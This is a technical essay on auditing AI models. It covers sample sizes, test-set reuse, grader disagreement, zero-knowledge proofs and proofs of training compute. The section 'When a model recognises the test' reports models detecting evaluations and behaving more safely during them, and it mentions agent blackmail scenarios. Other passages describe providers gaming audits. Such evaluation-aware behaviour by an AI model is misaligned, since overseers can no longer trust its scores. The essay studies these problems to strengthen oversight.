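These figures are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate, is loose when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation shows that the auditor of 10,000 items can guarantee a true error rate below 2% by lowering the pass mark from 300 errors to 135, with both risks still under 0.001.

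The risk that a bad model passes is roughly the sum of the proof system's soundness error and the sampling error. With a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ and a sampling error of 1 in 1,500, the soundness error is negligible, so a larger sample would reduce the risk but a stronger proof system would not. This figure applies to a single attempt, so the auditor also has to know how many models the provider has submitted.

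Fairness audits need larger samples because their precision depends on the size of the smaller group. In Luck and colleagues' bound, the true difference between two groups' approval rates is at most t + 4δ, where t is the certificate's threshold. The risk that this guarantee fails is at most 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the size of the smaller group. If 500 of 10,000 applicants belong to the smaller group, keeping the risk at 0.001 requires a δ of about 0.09. A certificate with a threshold of 5 percentage points then guarantees only that the true difference is at most about 41 points. Drawing 5,000 applicants from each group would reduce this limit to about 17 points.

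Large samples are practical, at least for small models. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a protocol in which two parties generate random numbers that neither of them controls. For an ensemble of 100 small decision trees and 10,000 samples, the provider takes 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor takes two seconds to check it.

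### Zero failures in 10,000 tests

An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for loan decisions, but many safety claims concern failures that should almost never happen, such as instructions for making a weapon. Suppose a model goes through 10,000 independent tests without a single such failure. If it fails with probability p on each use, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is 5% when

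p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

so a clean result leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures in 10,000 uses. For a service with 100 million uses a day, that allows 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 30,000. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 47,000 a day.

After n tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so halving the bound takes twice as many tests. To bring it down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 300 million tests with no failures, as many as three days of real use. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost about 19 million dollars.

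Auditors can get a tighter bound if they know which kinds of prompts are likely to cause failures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns explosives. A random sample of 10,000 prompts will contain about ten of them, too few to reveal much. If the auditor instead draws all 10,000 prompts from that category and finds no failures, the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to the category alone. With 100,000 such prompts a day, the bound is 30 failures a day instead of 30,000. However, the auditor has to know how common the category is, and the result doesn't cover harmful replies to prompts outside it.

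### Why a test set wears out

Reusing test items after an audit of the kind just described would be a mistake, even though new ones cost money, because the provider received the items in step 2 and can fit its next model to them. Luck and colleagues list three alternatives. The auditor can collect new data for each audit, audit continuously on users' data, or hide the test items through secure multiparty computation, which lets parties compute on their combined data without revealing it to each other. An enclave like the one in *Attestable Audits* can also hide the test items.

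Hiding the test items helps, but the scores still carry information about them. Suppose a provider changes its model and the score on 1,000 hidden items rises from 98.0% to 98.1%. The new model may be better, or it may just happen to get one more of these items right. The provider keeps the change and tries another. After many rounds, the model has accumulated changes that suit these particular items, and its score overstates how well it does on others. As Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*, a model that a team has changed in response to a test score is no longer independent of the test data. Hoeffding's inequality assumes this independence, so it no longer applies directly.

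Feedback from earlier scores makes a test set less reliable than the number of models does. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a bound for a provider that fixes k models before seeing any scores. With n test items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). To keep ε at 0.02 and the risk at 0.001, an auditor needs about 9,500 items for one model and about 18,100 for a thousand, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of k. If each model can depend on earlier scores, the number of items needed for accurate scores can grow with the square root of k.

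*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a remedy called the reusable holdout. The developer has no direct access to the hidden test set, or holdout, and instead submits each model to an algorithm that compares its scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the developer receives a score with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect an answer, so the developer learns little about particular test items.

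A holdout of n items can support an enormous number of checks in this way, as long as the two scores disagree fewer than roughly n² times. This limit is close to the best possible. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, note that no method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions without special assumptions. They also prove that the noise is necessary against an opponent with unlimited computing power, who can defeat any method without randomness after n questions, up to a logarithmic factor. Pseudorandom noise is enough against realistic opponents. The n² rule leaves out constant factors, so a holdout of 10,000 items may not safely support 100 million questions.

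Proving an exact score, as with the benchmark relation R, gives the provider more feedback than the auditor needs to make a decision. Proving only that the score reached a public threshold would reduce that feedback.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards, where only the best score matters. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, which keeps the feedback short however many models a team submits. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

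The guarantee is still weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a risk of 0.001, Blum and Hardt's formula allows the published best score to be off by about 16 percentage points, even with the best choice of η. For a single model fixed in advance, the bound is about two points. The 16-point figure is a worst-case bound, and the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack.

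One version of the Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A provider that submits models through subsidiaries or partners could increase the number of items needed in the same way.

Safety evaluations pose another difficulty because they usually report several scores, such as toxicity, bias and dangerous knowledge. A model can then set a record under one weighting of the scores but not another, so more submissions trigger feedback. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square-root rate that the Ladder was meant to avoid.

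They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten them on all tasks. The table shows how often the attacker's final entry came first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones.

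| Benchmark | Feedback on overall records only | Feedback on task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public rankings from over a hundred Kaggle competitions with final rankings on data that the organisers used only once, and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews possible reasons, including that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem they describe arises in normal development. But competitors who want to build a good model are a poor guide to how a provider that mainly wants a certificate will behave, so an auditor has reason to plan for the worst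 case.

### When deployment differs from the sample

Researchers have also tested for overfitting by building new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), the main cause was distribution shift, meaning that the new images came from a somewhat different distribution, rather than years of reusing the old test sets. Most of the improvements developers had made on the old images carried over to the new ones, whereas they should have largely disappeared if developers had merely fitted their models to the old images.

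The commit-sample-prove audit has this problem too. Its guarantee applies to D, the distribution the auditor sampled, and extends to real use only if D matches the deployment distribution. In the ImageNet case, accuracy dropped by more than ten points even though people were trying to reproduce the original distribution. That drop is several times the two-point margin in the audit of 10,000 items.

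If the auditor never sampled a kind of input that makes up a share τ of real inputs, the true failure rate can exceed the certified one by up to τ. Suppose the model with no failures in 10,000 tests receives 1% of its real prompts in a language missing from D. Its failure rate could be as high as 1.03%, or about a million failures a day instead of 30,000. Testing more samples from D could not bring that upper bound below 1%.

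Public benchmarks are an extreme case. Even if an auditor drew random questions from MMLU only after the provider's commitment, the small BART model that had trained on the test would pass. Its score would hold for the rest of MMLU, but D would be a fixed list of questions that the provider already had.

The formulas above also require the items to be independent. Real prompts come in conversations, and many come from the same users or concern the same events. A thousand prompts from ten users can therefore provide less information than a thousand prompts from a thousand users, and the formulas would overstate the auditor's confidence. Most of the theory of test-set reuse also assumes independence, and *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers understand much less about correlated data.

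The most direct way to match the deployment distribution is to sample from deployment. OATH does this for fairness because certificates based on a fixed dataset can fail under distribution shift, as the conference paper *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* explains. For a chatbot, the auditor could draw a random sample from a log of real conversations after the provider commits to the log and the model. This is harder than checking loan decisions, since someone has to grade each reply and users may not want an auditor to read their conversations.

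Even then, the sample represents only past use. Users' habits change, and people who want harmful answers look for prompts that work and share the ones they find. A failure that was too rare to appear in September's sample can become common in October, even though the model has not changed and the proof is still valid.

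## From a score to the property it is named after

Suppose a provider serves exactly the model it committed to, and the auditor drew the 1,000 prompts from real conversations after the commitment. The 98% then applies to future replies too, within sampling error. But the 98% is only the share of replies that the grader passed, and the grader's standard for "safe" may differ from that of the people who rely on the certificate.

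Psychologists have long had this problem because they can't measure intelligence or personality directly, so they ask whether a test has construct validity. For language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. A proof can't supply the missing evidence, because the relation R takes the audit set and the grader as given.

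### Two definitions of a fair lender

Exact definitions don't remove the problem. The OATH certificate uses a definition of fairness called demographic parity, and limits the difference between two groups' approval rates. Another definition, equalized odds, compares error rates by requiring the two groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) reduces both definitions to simple frequencies that an auditor can check, four for demographic parity and eight for equalized odds.

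Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. The table shows the approvals of two possible models.

| Approved | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Of those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
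| Of those who would default | 0 of 40 (0%) | 15 of 70 (21%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 70 (0%) |

Model 1 meets demographic parity exactly, so its lender could get a valid certificate at any threshold. But the model rejects a quarter of the reliable borrowers in group A and none in group B. Model 2 makes no mistakes and meets equalized odds, but its approval rates differ by 30 percentage points between the groups, so it fails demographic parity.

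A better model would not resolve the conflict. Let b be the share of a group that would repay, T the approval rate among those people, and F the approval rate among those who would default. The group's overall approval rate is

T·b + F·(1 − b)

If T and F are the same in both groups, the overall approval rates differ by (T − F)·(b_A − b_B). The shares b differ by 0.3 here, so a model can meet both definitions only if T = F, meaning it approves unreliable borrowers as often as reliable ones. Even if the approval rates can differ by up to 5 points, equalized odds would limit T − F to about 17 points.

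The two definitions also need different data. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a proof of equalized odds depends on someone's estimate of that. Demographic parity needs only the decisions, so it is easier to prove, but that doesn't make it a better definition.

Even within one definition of fairness, the result depends on how the auditor measures distance from it. Couteau and colleagues mention two measures for demographic parity: the difference between the approval rates, and one minus their ratio. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 51% and 50%, but the second measure gives 50% for the first pair and about 2% for the second. A "proved fair" certificate therefore means little without the definition, the measure and the threshold.

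### What refusal and toxicity rates leave out

Safety scores are less precise than fairness measures, and their names suggest more than the scores measure. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in the audit set that a model declines, so a model that declines every request scores 100%. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a strong trade-off between scores for refusing harmful requests and scores on over-refusal tests, which check that a model still answers harmless ones. A provider can close this part of the gap by proving both scores for the same commitment and settings.

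A toxicity rate counts a mild insult the same as a violent threat, and it may omit polite, accurate instructions for making a bomb.

Tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can have similar blind spots. Of the 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 measure only safety, so they may not distinguish a careful agent from one that does nothing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Another, R-Judge, asks a model to sort 571 records of agents' actions into safe and unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share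 π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, that is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. A provider could prove such a score for a program that can't recognise danger at all.

How much harm a score implies also depends on what users ask for and how bad each failure is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. To take account of how common each kind of request is, the team suggests multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real prompts in that category. The table applies this formula to their figures for Claude 3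 Haiku, an older model. (The paper prints different results for the last two categories, which do not follow from its own formula.)

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real prompts | Not refused, per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

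The model refuses sexual prompts at a higher rate than violent ones, yet it answers about six times as many sexual prompts because users send more of them. These estimates are rough, since real prompts in a category may be milder than the test prompts. They also leave out severity, and eleven bad answers about self-harm could do more damage than 9,014 about sex.

### Safety scores and general capability

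A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks into one number, using the weights that best captured how the models differed. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this number and the scores on each safety benchmark, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and −1 means the orders are reversed.

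The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average. More capable models tended to do worse on another safety test, which measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. The correlation there was −0.67. Sometimes the scoring formula mattered more than the topic, as when two ways of scoring whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy gave correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20.

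Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. If a safety score correlates highly with capability, an auditor learns little more from a proof of that score than from an ordinary capability test. The score may still be valid, since a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents.

Capability tests still largely agree. In a recent snapshot of frontier models, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4% of the variation in scores to a single component. Safety tests agree much less. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability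 was negative. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Weak agreement may mean that a word like "bias" covers several things, rather than that the tests are bad.

One example is BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests.

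Wang and colleagues found similarly mixed results for agents. Capability, measured with two knowledge tests, correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40. They call the analysis exploratory, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. They also found that small samples easily mislead. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

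Only some safety benchmarks, therefore, measure capability. An auditor needs the correlation for the particular benchmark in the proof, which is easy to calculate because Desai and colleagues have published their models' outputs and scores.

### Marks from a judge model

Many safety tests have no answer key, so a second language model reads each reply and marks it. The provider can include this judge in the proof:

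R_judge = { ((c, c_J, S, s), (w, v)) : Commit(w) = c, Commit(v) = c_J and the average of J(x, f(x; w); v) over S is s }

Here J is the judge, v is its weights, and c_J is the commitment to those weights. The proof prevents the provider from inventing marks or secretly replacing the judge. It shows that this judge gave these marks, but not that the marks were right.

Suppose the judge misses half of all unsafe replies and never flags a safe one. If it flags 20 of the 1,000 replies, about 40 are actually unsafe, so the model is about 96% safe rather than 98%. A larger audit set would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The auditor has to find the judge's error rate separately, for example by having people label a random sample of replies, including ones the judge passed.

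Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with careful human graders, because the judges may make the same mistakes. When Wang and colleagues swapped the judge in two of their tests, the models' scores hardly changed, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. On AgentHarm, the agreement with a second judge was only 0.69. Desai and colleagues compared how tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models. Once they separated tests marked by a judge model from all others, sharing that format predicted similar rankings, but sharing a topic did not. This suggests that a judge-marked score partly reflects what judges reward in general, regardless of what the test is named after, though it doesn't prove that the judges were wrong.

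### How disagreement between graders limits an audit

Human graders can understand cases that a judge model misreads, but their time is expensive. Couteau and colleagues therefore designed protocols in which the provider does most of the grading and the auditor checks a small part of it. The provider claims that a certain share of replies is safe. The auditor should accept if the claim is within ε_c of the true share and reject if it is off by more than ε_f. The difference between these limits is the gap, g = ε_f − ε_c. (In this protocol g is a number, not the grader in the relation R.)

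If both sides would give every reply the same mark, a simple version is enough:

1. The auditor draws m random prompts and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider grades the model's replies and returns all m marks.
3. The auditor checks that the average is close to the claim, then grades k randomly chosen replies and compares the marks.

To support a false claim, the provider would have to falsify at least a fraction g/4 of the marks. The chance that k random checks all miss the false marks is at most (1 − g/4)^k. For a gap g of two percentage points and a 5% risk of a wrong verdict, about 87,600 prompts and 736 checks are enough. An auditor without the provider's help would have to grade about 18,400 replies. At two minutes each, that takes about 615 hours, compared with 25 hours for the 736 checks.

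In general, the number of replies the auditor has to grade grows in proportion to 1/g, but the number of prompts grows with 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation with the provider can avoid the 1/g² growth in prompts, except when the rates are very close to 0 or 1. If a public program generates the prompts, the auditor needs only about 1/g prompts as well. The certificate then covers the program's prompts, which may differ from those of real users.

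Real graders often disagree about safety, and in this simple version a single disagreement would make an honest provider look dishonest. A second protocol allows for this. Suppose the two sides' marks can differ by any amount on a share ρ of replies and by at most γ on the rest. Their average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

With pass-or-fail marks, γ is zero, so κ is the share of replies on which the graders disagree. Because the auditor sees only its own marks, an honest claim can look worse than it is and a false one can look better, by up to κ either way. The usable gap therefore shrinks from g to g − 2κ.

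In this protocol, the provider first states the total of its marks. It then splits the sample in half and states the total for each half before learning which one the auditor will examine. The two sides keep splitting the chosen half until one reply remains, and the auditor grades it. If the provider's total is false, some of the marks it claims must also be false, so repeating the process keeps turning up mismatches with the auditor's grades. An honest provider produces mismatches only on replies that the graders really disagree about. The auditor accepts if the mismatches stay below a set limit.

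The table gives the numbers that the theorem guarantees are enough for g = 0.02 and a 5% risk of error.

| Disagreement κ | Usable gap g − 2κ | Prompts to sample | Replies the auditor grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 438,000 | 6,600 |
| 0.5% | 1 point | 1.75 million | 26,300 |
| 0.8% | 0.4 points | 11 million | 164,000 |
| 1% | none | impossible | impossible |

This protocol needs more checks than the simple one even when the graders agree on every reply, because it has to allow for disagreement. For pass-or-fail marks, the limit at 2κ also applies to every other protocol. If the provider's graders and the auditor's graders disagree on 5% of replies, the gap has to exceed 10 points. Without knowing more about where they disagree, the auditor could not reliably tell a true claim of 98% from a false one where the provider's own graders would have passed only 88%, however many replies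 it sampled.

The protocol also takes κ as given, so the auditor has to estimate it, for example by asking both teams to grade the same replies. A clearer rubric may reduce κ. Even if the teams agree perfectly, the certified number is still the average mark that the provider's graders would give, and the rubric could be wrong even if both teams follow it faithfully.

### Expert judgement and zero knowledge

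In these protocols, the auditor sees the replies it grades, but a provider may want to keep them secret, for instance because they contain dangerous information. If the judge is a program, a zero-knowledge proof can hide the replies, because the judge's computation becomes part of the relation. A human expert's judgment or a laboratory experiment can't be included in the relation this way, so the proof has to refer to answers from outside. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that such checks cannot in general be zero-knowledge.

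One of the paper's examples is a company that wants to convince a partner that its secret drug molecule passes a set of laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule's structure. The paper simplifies this to a huge table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The company claims to know a row in which every entry is a pass. Anyone can ask the laboratory for an entry, but only by naming the molecule.

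Suppose no such molecule exists, and a dishonest company picks a molecule at random, pretends that it passed every test, and otherwise follows the protocol. It sends exactly the messages that an honest company would send if the molecule had passed. The partner can expose the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, so it has to know which molecule it is. Any protocol that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore reveal the honest company's secret.

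The theorem assumes that test results are random and independent, and it shows only that some checks of this kind can't be private. It still applies if the partner is willing to do far more work than the original tests required. It also extends to debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Digital signatures offer a way out. Whenever the expert or laboratory answers a question, it signs the question and the answer together. Anyone with its public key, vk, can check the signature without repeating the question. For a safety score with human marks, the relation would be

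R_signed = { ((c, S, s, vk), (w, marks, signatures)) : Commit(w) = c, each signature is valid under vk for its prompt, reply and mark, and the marks average s }

Everything in this relation is ordinary computation, so the provider can prove it in zero knowledge, without showing the auditor the replies or the individual marks. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation that consults an outside source, under a standard assumption about hash functions.

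The auditor now has to trust the signer instead of asking the questions itself. The signer sees every reply, and it must sign only genuine answers and protect its key. The expert may still be mistaken, because a signature shows only who gave a mark. The theorem also assumes that a question always gets the same answer, but a person may mark the same reply differently on another day. A provider could therefore ask repeatedly and keep the best mark, unless the signer numbers its answers and the statement has to account for all of them.

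### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfect score may not describe how a model behaves with users if the model can tell that it is being tested. If the test inputs and settings are indistinguishable from real ones, the model can't tell. But auditors have to invent many safety tests because the situations they worry about are too rare to find in ordinary logs, and invented situations often look artificial.

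Recent models often notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's safety tests, says that the model recognises evaluations at significant rates and does not always say so. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is much more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could distinguish tests from real use when asked. However, it also built a simulation of an AI company's coding environment that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use, so better tests can reduce the problem.

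Models that recognise they are being evaluated do not always change their behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link this recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. According to its review, Aranguri and Bloom found that voicing such awareness raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open-weight reasoning models.

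In a harder case from the same review, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that system cards typically measure whether a model recognizes a test by having a second model search its written reasoning for mentions of one. That method would miss these models.

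The effect on a proved score can be large. Suppose a chatbot recognises 800 of the 1,000 test prompts as tests and answers all of them safely. Its 20 failures are then all among the other 200 prompts, a failure rate of 10%. If users' prompts never look like tests to the chatbot and are otherwise similar, it answers 90% of them safely, although the proof of its 98% score is valid. Committing to the weights before the auditor draws the prompts does not prevent this, because the model can behave differently with the same weights.

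Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency (Anthropic's explanation is quoted in Willison, 2025). A cryptographic proof of those results would not have made them more representative.

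Sampling from logged conversations avoids the problem for everyday use. The auditor still needs invented tests for rare and dangerous situations, and should ask how often the model recognised them as tests, alongside the score. If the model passes all 1,000 prompts but recognised 800 as tests, only the other 200 are good evidence about real use. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate then rises from about 0.3% to 1.5%, and even that is too low if the model recognised some of the 200 without saying so.

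## Claims about training compute, training data and architecture

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, but it can't change how much computation its training took, which data went into it or how many parameters it has. Providers can make provable claims about all three without an audit set or a grader. But these claims don't describe the model's behaviour, so an auditor needs a separate argument to connect how a provider made the model with how it behaves.

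### The EU and US compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total, and this classification brings extra duties. A US executive order of 2023 set a similar threshold at 10²⁶, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold and below the former US one.

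Developers can estimate the total from their hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a family of language models, uses a formula from the EU's guidelines:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the average share of that speed they reached. For example, 16,384 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second and average 40% of that speed perform 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days.

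The compute total depends on what the developer counts. Thomson's figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. They also include 32 extra chips per stage that ran judge models to score those answers. A developer that left out the judges would report less compute for the same training.

Researchers also disagree about where to set a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numerical limits. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, and the highest would allow a training run 26 times as large as that model's.

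### Proving a training run

The EU rule relies on companies' own reports. Proving every step of a large training run would be far too slow with current systems. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving only a random sample. Their design, which nobody has built yet, has three stages:

1. Before training, the provider publishes a hash that commits it to a private training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification covers the architecture, the number format, the order of the data and the rule for updating the weights.
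2. During training, the provider hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and publishes the hashes in a chain. A device on the cables between servers, ideally one that the auditor owns, separately hashes the traffic. Without this device, the provider could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place.
3. Once the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed selects the steps, layers and numbers to check. The provider reruns those parts and proves in zero knowledge that they match the specification, the published hashes and the observed traffic.

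To enforce a compute limit, each proof also carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

F_step(t) is the number of operations in step t, which follows from the specification. A provider that wanted to understate its compute would have to hide a larger model, extra steps or extra data. A larger model would not fit the committed hashes, and extra steps would show up in the network traffic. If the provider trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training inputs would expose it with probability

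1 − α^(−Q)

A 99% chance of detection requires two checks if the provider used ten times the declared data, seven if it used twice the declared amount, and 49 if it used 10% more than declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

Checking that the whole procedure was followed takes more computation. The table shows their suggested mix of checks for a 100,000-step training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, with proofs generated on 1,024 processors.

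| What the provider proves | Time per proof | Number of proofs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is small compared with a $100 million training budget, but it provides limited assurance. If 1% of the steps were wrong, an auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing every wrong step. But fully proving 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million, and the suggested mix includes full proofs of only ten. Even with 1,000 checks, a single bad step among 100,000 would go undetected 99% of the time.

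The estimated overhead for the provider is 2 to 10% of the training budget. Most of it comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time, so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. The hashing would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%. The 2 to 10% estimate leaves out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting single matrix multiplications across chips, which could add another 6 to 10% until someone writes a faster routine for it.

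The design covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), training runs spread over several data centres or traffic inside a server. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step for a large language model in the chips' own number format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest part of their plan, and estimate that a working prototype would take about three years.

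Another gap is that the basic design requires the provider to commit to the initial weights but not to prove that they were random. If the provider started from a model it had already trained elsewhere, the running total would still begin at zero. A proof that the initial weights came from a public random seed would close this gap, but the team leaves that check to a later version.

### Whether compute predicts danger

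One advantage of compute is that an authority can measure it before anyone uses the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that developers prefer to train frontier models in large clusters, which use too much power and take up too much space to hide. A model could also underperform on a capability test, but that wouldn't change the measurement of its training compute.

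According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous.

Distributed training threatens the first condition, because it could let a developer spread a large run over many small sites. Proposed remedies include registering clusters above a certain speed or memory size, tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. Proofs of training can't replace these measures, because a proof covers only the run that the provider declares.

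The second condition is harder to meet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute, so it barely changes the total, but it can change which requests a model refuses.

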